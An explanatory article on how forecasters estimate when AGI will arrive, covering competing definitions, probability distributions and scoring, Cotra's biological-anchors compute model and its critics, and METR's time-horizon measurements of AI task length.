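# How Forecasters Estimate When AGI Will Arrive

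## What an AGI forecast predicts and why it is hard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Governments, investors and AI companies all plan around guesses about when it will arrive, which vary widely. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported on experts who think that superintelligent AI, a higher bar than AGI, could come as soon as 2027. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance of machines that beat people at every task by 2047, and of machines that can do every job by 2116. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about the technology, but much of it arises because forecasters use similar words for different events.

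### Where forecasters draw the line

OpenAI's charter describes AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the policy research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition. Sarma and colleagues concede that this definition leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most".

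The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters, and uses a tighter definition of AGI. To qualify, a commercially available system must be able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system that falls short in even one of these occupations is not AGI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues drew on intelligence testing instead. In 2025 they split general intelligence into ten domains, such as memory and reasoning, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% on a scale meant to reflect a well-educated adult.

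Surveys of AI researchers mostly use an older term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues say it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", the same wording as in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Other researchers have used the term for less demanding definitions, and combining a date from one source with a definition from another produces a forecast that nobody made. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey, one sample of respondents gave dates for machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while a second sample got the every-task wording. Sarma and colleagues at one point describe HLMI as doing most human professions as well as a typical human, and attach the 2023 survey's numbers to that description.

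Full automation of labour, another survey term, is the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Its definition is nearly the same as that of HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks. But survey respondents put the two 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not claim to know why.

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" (TAI) in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition does not compare AI with human workers. Modellers often represent this change as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

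Some forecasters don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and he counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous ten. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it is unclear what he could grade this one against.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

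Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that underlie the definitions. A capability exists once some system has it, perhaps only inside the company that trained it. Deployment happens when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. Social transformation starts when the effects appear in productivity, employment or relations between states.

HLMI and full automation of labour are both defined by what AI is capable of, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The LEAP definition depends partly on deployment, since the system has to be on sale and fairly cheap. TAI is defined by the transformation that AI causes.

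The gaps between these events can be long. American factories had been adopting electricity for two to four decades before productivity rose across the whole sector. So a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. The gaps could also be short. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a very capable system might help with its own roll-out. The order is also uncertain. Some people who expect gradual progress think that AI weaker than AGI will transform the world before AGI exists.

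Forecasting targets are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording excludes deployment. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their own respondents also took the question to include deployment.

### A timeline is a distribution

Forecasters call a prediction of AGI's arrival a timeline. Properly it is a probability for each year. The single year that people quote is usually the median, meaning the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, and it hides most of what the forecaster believes. Take two invented forecasters, Ada and Bruno, writing at the end of 2026:

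| Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of | Ada | Bruno |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 35% | 5% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 58% | 85% |
| 2100 | 75% | 99% |

Two forecasters, Ada and Bruno, might both give 2040 as their median date for AGI but have different expectations about how it will arrive. Ada thinks that current methods will either get there within a few years or stall for a long time. Bruno expects the work to take a long time and thinks he knows roughly how much is left. Ada's probability of AGI within the next five years is seven times Bruno's, a difference that would matter greatly to a legislator deciding whether to hurry a safety bill. Bruno gives the higher probability of AGI by 2050. Ada also leaves a 25% chance that AGI does not come this century, and possibly never comes, so her forecast may have no meaningful average date, although it still has a median.

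Forecasts are often reported as a single date, without the probability distribution behind it. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) calls 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment" of *AI 2027*, a scenario that a team from the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. But a forecast made as part of that project gave only about a 25% chance that superhuman coders, a narrower milestone than AGI, would arrive in 2027, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

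Few people have a whole probability curve in mind, so Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points, then averaged the curves across respondents. Their forecast of 2047 for HLMI is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

### Conditional forecasts

The 2047 date is also a conditional forecast, meaning that it applies only if a stated assumption holds. Grace and colleagues asked for HLMI dates assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption", so a war that stopped research for a decade would not count against the forecast.

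The LEAP results show how much the condition can matter. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert puts a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The number that travels is 2050. But the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. To reach an overall 50%, the conditional curve has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which lies halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median falls somewhere around 2057. (This is rough. It multiplies medians of separate answers and draws a straight line between two points.)

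Another difficulty is that the panelists were predicting what panelists will say. An earlier LEAP question also asked for this kind of prediction, and the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario itself, and the institute reworded it after a critic objected. The two are different because an expert could be certain that rapid progress will not happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it has.

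### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecast's date has passed, anyone can check it. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 80% of the things given an 80% chance come true. The Brier score turns a record into one number. For each question, take the difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all *N* questions:

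Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight of them happen. Each event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each that didn't scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. A forecaster who said 99% every time would score 0.196 on the same events, and one who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

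If 2031 ends without AGI, Ada's 35% forecast gets a squared-error penalty of about 0.12 and Bruno's 5% forecast gets 0.0025. Bruno's score is better, but Ada also thought this outcome was more likely than not, so it is only weak evidence against her forecast, and a single event can't show whether Bruno was more skilled or just luckier.

### Why nobody has an established method

AGI is a single event that has not happened, so no AGI forecast has resolved in a way that lets us measure calibration on the question itself. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2024 that for judgements about AI's future "there are no established methods of making them well", and Sarma and colleagues found much the same in 2026.

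Shorter-range forecasts do resolve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them and found that most people, himself included, had expected slower progress than occurred. That is useful evidence, but a good record on precise questions about the next year or two may not carry over to a vague question about something decades away. It is also unclear whose judgement to trust. AI researchers know the technology but mostly have no forecasting record, while superforecasters, who are selected for exceptional results in forecasting tournaments, tend to know less about the technology. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for weighting one group against the other.

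The disputed definitions also make forecasting harder because current systems have uneven abilities. A model may write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning. A system that beats people in 80% of domains might be nearly AGI or far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%.

Forecasts can also affect when AGI arrives. A prediction of early AGI attracts money and talent, which may bring AGI forward, or it alarms regulators, who may delay it. Chipmakers, for example, came to treat Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips as a schedule, since any firm that fell behind it expected to fall behind its rivals. If a forecaster's warning persuades governments to slow development, the forecast will look wrong because governments acted on it.

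Sarma and colleagues describe AGI forecasting as an immature field in which single teams or individuals built the influential models and nobody has systematically replicated them. They rate growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as robust signals, and specific predicted years as weak ones. By "robust" they mean that a signal is consistent and independent, and they do not claim that it makes a date accurate. Even the independence seems doubtful for the shift towards earlier dates, because people who answer surveys, trade on prediction markets and build models follow much of the same news. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared social networks can produce shared errors. Language models drafted most of their review, and although the human authors checked and revised the text, they missed the muddles over HLMI and full automation of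 labour.

### Inside view, outside view, and the approaches in use

Without a tested method, a forecaster has to choose whether to start from the inside view or the outside view. The inside view means reasoning from the details of the case, such as how fast chips improve and what the newest models still get wrong. The outside view means setting most of those details aside and asking how often similar cases turned out a given way. The similar cases are called the reference class, and the frequency is called the base rate. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, part of a textbook on AI safety, recommends averaging three to five comparable cases, such as earlier technological revolutions, and departing from that baseline only on strong evidence.

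Inside-view forecasts tend to leave out unforeseen delays, and outside-view forecasts depend on the choice of reference class, which can by itself determine the answer. In practice, forecasters combine the two. For example, someone who extends a trend in computing power uses data from AI, but their confidence that it will continue comes partly from how similar trends have fared in other technologies.

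These are the main approaches, with some of the people who rely on them:

- Ajeya Cotra, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and later the research group Epoch AI estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when someone could afford it.
- METR, which tests AI systems, tracks how long a task successive models can complete, and the AI Futures Project extends such performance trends towards AGI.
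- AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of AI researchers, has also studied reference classes and the base rates that they supply.
- The computer scientist Yann LeCun reasons from what a general agent would need, such as a model of the world and the ability to plan, and argues that today's language models lack it.
- Economists model how automation would feed into growth, and some analysts read an implied forecast out of asset prices or corporate investment.
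- Survey researchers at AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute ask experts directly, the latter by returning to the same panel.
- Metaculus and Manifold, two public platforms, pool the predictions of large numbers of volunteers and reward accuracy through scoring rules or market prices.

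## Extrapolating computing power

The computation used to train AI systems has grown more regularly than almost anything else in the field. It rose by a factor of about ten billion between 2010 and 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the best-known forecast based on computing power. Many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers could afford to run them at scale. Brains show that a finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. A forecaster who could estimate that amount and project when a developer could buy it could estimate when AGI will arrive.

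In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the growth of computer hardware with the processing power of the brain and expected strong AI in about 2010. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later made a similar comparison and estimated 2029. Both men mainly estimated when a computer could run as fast as a brain. But developers also have to train a modern system, which takes vastly more computation than running the finished system for a second.

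Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when a developer might be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single model that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were running. The forecast requires an estimate of how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, and a projection of when someone could pay for that many.

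### How much computation training might take

It isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain, so Cotra used six rival answers, which she called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a human brain performs from birth to peak productivity. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP over about 10⁹ seconds (32 years). She raised this a thousandfold because machines learn from far more experience than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. She still thought the anchor unlikely to be right, since AI companies could already have afforded training runs of roughly this size and had produced nothing transformative.

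The evolution anchor is all the computation that animal brains have done since the first neurons appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra took a nematode worm, at 10⁴ FLOP per second, as the average ancestor and assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. With uncertainty included, the anchors range from about 10²⁴ FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² FLOP at the high end of the evolution anchor.

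Cotra relied most on three neural-network anchors, which take the size of the model from the brain and the amount of training from machine learning. She assumed that the model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much material as a person does in a second. This is ten times her figure for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. At the ratios typical of existing networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost is then

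Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*^α)

where *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. The part in brackets is the number of data points. *H*, the effective horizon length, is how long the model has to run before anyone can tell whether a small change to it was an improvement.

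Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but a transformative model might have to learn how to master new skills over months, and a single data point could then last a subjective year. Her medium range runs from 17 minutes to 12 days, with a midpoint of about nine hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds. The median requirement for this range is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which implies about 10¹⁴ data points (10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴).

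The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes, not all possible brains. Cotra checked this against mice, whose genome is about as big as ours. If genome size determined the cost, a model that learns new video games as well as a person might have cost about $2.25 million to train in 2020, but nobody had built one despite various attempts.

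| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

These medians account for what developers had already tried. DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, so Cotra ruled out anything below that and discounted values up to 10²⁷. She set the weights by her own judgement. She gave about an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough, but could see how someone else might say a third.

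### When someone could afford it

Cotra projected three supply-side trends, which *Grokking bioanchors* summarises. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a ceiling based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. Forecasters now call the combined quantity effective compute, which Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy defines as a measure of both computation and the quality of the algorithms.

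The crossing date for the medium-horizon requirement is the year when the largest training run reaches 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of effective compute. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, which implies that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP around 2020. The price of compute halves twice by 2025, so a dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, they are four times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020, so that run's effective compute is 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

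That falls short by a factor of about 19 million, or 24.2 doublings. Spending adds half a doubling a year, and prices and algorithms add 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3. Closing the gap takes 24.2 / 1.3 = 18.6 years, so the lines cross late in 2043, or in 2044 if the ceiling on spending is included. The same arithmetic gives about 2035 for the short-horizon median and 2058 for the long-horizon one. The long-horizon requirement is ten million times larger, but it adds only 23 years because growth is exponential.

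Cotra's model repeats this calculation for the whole distribution of computing requirements. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of that distribution that a developer could afford by then. The result is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. (The worked example doesn't reproduce that median exactly because it uses single numbers and ignores the limits on algorithmic progress.) Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model gave too much probability to the near term, because it left out bottlenecks such as regulation, and too little to later decades, because researchers would probably find other routes to transformative AI.

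In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Epoch AI, whose staff trusted her model most in their review of timelines, list two of her reasons: she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, and she had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would produce transformative AI. She had also become slightly less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

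### The dispute over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of invented conversations that starts with Moravec's missed date. He argues that machines won't use computation the way brains or evolution did, so the amount biology used is a poor guide to how much engineers will need. He says that amount depends on what engineers know, and that a new method can cut it enormously. He accepts that people can predict that AGI will come eventually, but thinks they almost never predict correctly when a new invention will arrive until it is about two years away. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

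Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Cotra asked when it would become affordable to build transformative AI by an unusually brute-force route, training one enormous model with the methods of 2020. She did not predict that developers would take that route. If a cleverer one exists, AI comes sooner, so her answer is closer to a soft upper limit on the date. Karnofsky developed this defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he also accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised. Cotra had already partly answered Yudkowsky in the report, where she remarked that researchers would probably find other routes in the later decades.

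The defence works, but it makes the model much less informative. An upper limit around 2050 is compatible with Yudkowsky's expectations. He once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) notes that he wasn't entirely serious. If the model only supplies a limit, its 8% for 2030 isn't an estimate of how likely AI is to arrive by then. Cotra nevertheless published a probability for each year, and others used her median as a forecast.

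Other critics accepted the framework but disputed its inputs. David Roodman's main complaint, in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was that an early draft was too "ecumenical". The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since steady exponential growth eventually makes any finite requirement affordable.

Rose Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* (2023) compares Cotra's figures for prices, spending and algorithms with those of forecasters in a 2022 tournament. Putting the tournament's figures into Cotra's model moves the median date from about 2050 to about 2090. A commenter replied that the computing requirement matters most, and that replacing only Cotra's distribution for it with his own gives a median of around 2030.

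Supporters see this flexibility as an advantage. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released her report, compared the framework to a climate model. Someone who believes that data is the main bottleneck can raise the requirement and make it fall more slowly, and the model will still produce a date. This is a good reason to use the framework to locate disagreements, but it isn't evidence for any particular date.

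### Replacing the brain with scaling laws

In 2023 Epoch AI tried to do without the brain. Its "direct approach" starts from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's error in predicting text falls as the computation used to train it grows. Some of the error is unavoidable, because human writing is itself unpredictable. The remainder, called the reducible loss, also measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. If the reducible loss is *r* per token (a word or part of a word), the judge's odds of being right grow on average by a factor of about *e*^*r* with each token. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 therefore takes roughly

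*n* = ln 20 / *r*

tokens. At *r* = 0.1 the judge needs about 30 tokens, and at *r* = 0.001 about 3,000, the length of a short paper. A model whose papers even an ideal judge couldn't tell from a scientist's could presumably do the scientist's work of writing them. The scaling law says how much computation would bring *r* down that far, and this amount is an upper limit, because a model might do the work well without writing like a person.

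This method avoids comparisons with worms and genomes, but the forecaster has to decide how long the indistinguishable text must be, which is much like choosing Cotra's horizon. The answer is very sensitive to the estimate of the unavoidable error, since *r* is a small difference between two larger numbers. The scaling law also has to hold far beyond the models researchers fitted it to.

### What the later measurements show

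By 2026, forecasters could check Cotra's growth rates. In February of that year, Scott Alexander published the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It draws on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model. Davidson had built on Cotra's model by adding the effect of AI on research.

Cotra's spending and price assumptions held up fairly well. Alexander judges both close to the measured trends and credits her with more or less foreseeing the boom in data centres. Hadshar cites Epoch AI's trend for the best chips, a tenfold gain in computation per dollar each decade, which is slightly slower than Cotra's assumption that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Cotra projected that the largest training run would cost $20 million in 2020 and $80 million in 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million,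 and Epoch AI estimated $50 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. These figures look low next to her projections, but she had assumed that unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as public ones. She did not account for developers also lengthening their training runs.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. She and Davidson assumed that efficiency improves by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's figure is 200%, a tripling. Computation itself grows 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected.

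Cotra had warned that she had studied algorithmic progress less than her other inputs. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition, which found that a network from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy. The computation required had therefore halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built yet. Her reasoning was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple gains, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task. Even for image recognition, a 2022 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found a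 halving every nine months.

Correcting this error alone, by replacing the 2.5-year doubling with a tripling every year, moves the crossing in the worked example above from 2044 to 2032. That supports Alexander's view that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra close to the dates that forecasters now discuss. He also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But that result doesn't come from the new growth rates alone, because Crox also lowered the amount of computation that AGI requires, on the grounds that AI could already automate roughly 1–10% of AI research tasks.

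The computing requirement is still unverified, and measurements of growth can't verify it. Cotra's effective horizon is the amount of experience behind each piece of training feedback, which is different from the length of the tasks that a model can do. A model trained mostly on short-horizon feedback may still learn to do long tasks, and Cotra gave this as a reason why a short horizon might be enough. Alexander confuses the two measures when he argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out because AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours and have not yet transformed the world. Current systems show that the lowest requirements in Cotra's distribution were wrong, but they don't settle whether the answer is nearer 10³¹ or 10³⁸.

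Yudkowsky's argument has a mixed record so far. Alexander sees no new paradigm like the one Yudkowsky expected to overturn the calculation, and progress has stayed smooth enough to measure in effective compute. But Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050, and forecasters have moved their estimates towards his.

Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as the dates Alexander treats as typical in 2026. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had criticised the model as overconfident because it used fixed numbers for price trends and algorithmic progress, though both were uncertain and could change over time. Sarma and colleagues trust computing trends, but they want independent teams to challenge the assumptions of models like Cotra's and compare the predictions with events, as researchers do for climate models.

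## Extrapolating measured performance

Forecasts based on computing power depend on a guess about how much AGI will need, and nobody can check that guess in advance. Other forecasters avoid this problem by extrapolating what AI systems can do. Definitions of AGI refer to tasks, so performance on tasks is a more direct measure of progress toward AGI than computing power is. A performance trend also includes the effects of chips, spending, data and better algorithms, so forecasters don't have to estimate each one separately.

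Until 2025, forecasters had no good long trend in AI performance to extend. Researchers measure performance with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and AI systems soon score near the maximum on each one. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that a forecaster in 2013 could have extended the trend in speech recognition scores to 2015, but could not have predicted from those scores that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

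### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate.

The researchers, most of them at METR, assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine-learning research. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. A computer can score every task.

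They then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

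Next they ran each AI model about eight times on each task, counted every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and β are fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which β × (ln *h* − ln *t*) equals ln 4, which gives *t* = *h* / 4^(1/β).

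In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If a model succeeds half the time on 100-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 20-minute tasks, its β is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86, and the same curve predicts a 20% success rate on 500-minute tasks. So a 50% horizon of 100 minutes doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person does in 100 minutes, and it doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

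Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The 50% horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, was two seconds, and that of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was 110 minutes. The line implies that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

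The straight line is a real finding, not something built into the method. In their statistical critique, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

The growth rate is also more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's human testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis did not test one bias that could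 affect the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, those tasks would take typical professionals longer than recorded, and the horizons of recent models are too low.

### How fast the horizon is growing

Kwa and colleagues already suspected that progress had sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new tasks, the doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts:

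| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Implied 50% horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 14 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 49 hours |

The last column extends each trend on the new tasks by 283 days from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. (The 2019 trend uses the original estimates for the oldest models, which METR did not test again.)

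Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in tasks. With the new tasks, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the trend line even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Early in 2026 forecasters had to choose between these trends. Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

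METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presented results on a new suite of tasks. The suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes models as weaker on open-ended work that calls for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week.

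OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so its horizon gives a test of the three trends. If a work week is 40 hours, the trend since 2024 came closest and the trend since 2019 was too low by a factor of almost three. The test is weak because METR changed the tasks in between, and because the starting estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes. But it favours forecasters who gave more weight to recent models.

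The faster pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, links it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending. Companies can expand a small part of their budget much faster than the whole, but only for a while. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far, but it comes from a press summary of one update, so a slowdown could already have begun.

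### Weak points in the measurement

Long tasks matter most for forecasting AGI, but METR has the least evidence about them. It had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the lengths of 29% of tasks in the whole suite. A constant error in these estimates would have little effect on the trend. But if experts overestimate the lengths of long tasks more than those of short ones, the estimates will inflate recent models' horizons and make growth look faster than it is.

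METR's suite also has too few tasks that the models fail, which makes it hard to put an upper limit on the horizon. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that this model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so nobody could tell whether the apparent jump from earlier models was real. David Rein of METR warned readers to take the noise in these estimates seriously.

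The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a machine. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, calls equating the two a flawed premise. It also questions whether horizons measured on software indicate much about other work, since models that could write programs still had trouble finding the r's in "strawberry". Nguyen and Fithian tested the link within METR's own tasks, letting the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time. They found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

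That could explain some of the fast growth in 2024, when leading models were crossing this range, but not the fast growth that followed. In Time Horizon 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days, entirely above the flat stretch.

Measured horizons also depend on who the human testers are. Kwa and colleagues compared two groups on a small set of real problems from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. The same systems would have had far shorter horizons if measured against the maintainers' times. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of testers is so small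 and biased, and the tasks so unrealistic, that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. His complaint about the sample is a good reason to distrust claims that an AI "can do a week's work", but a weaker reason to distrust the doubling time, which stays the same if an error changes every task's time by the same proportion.

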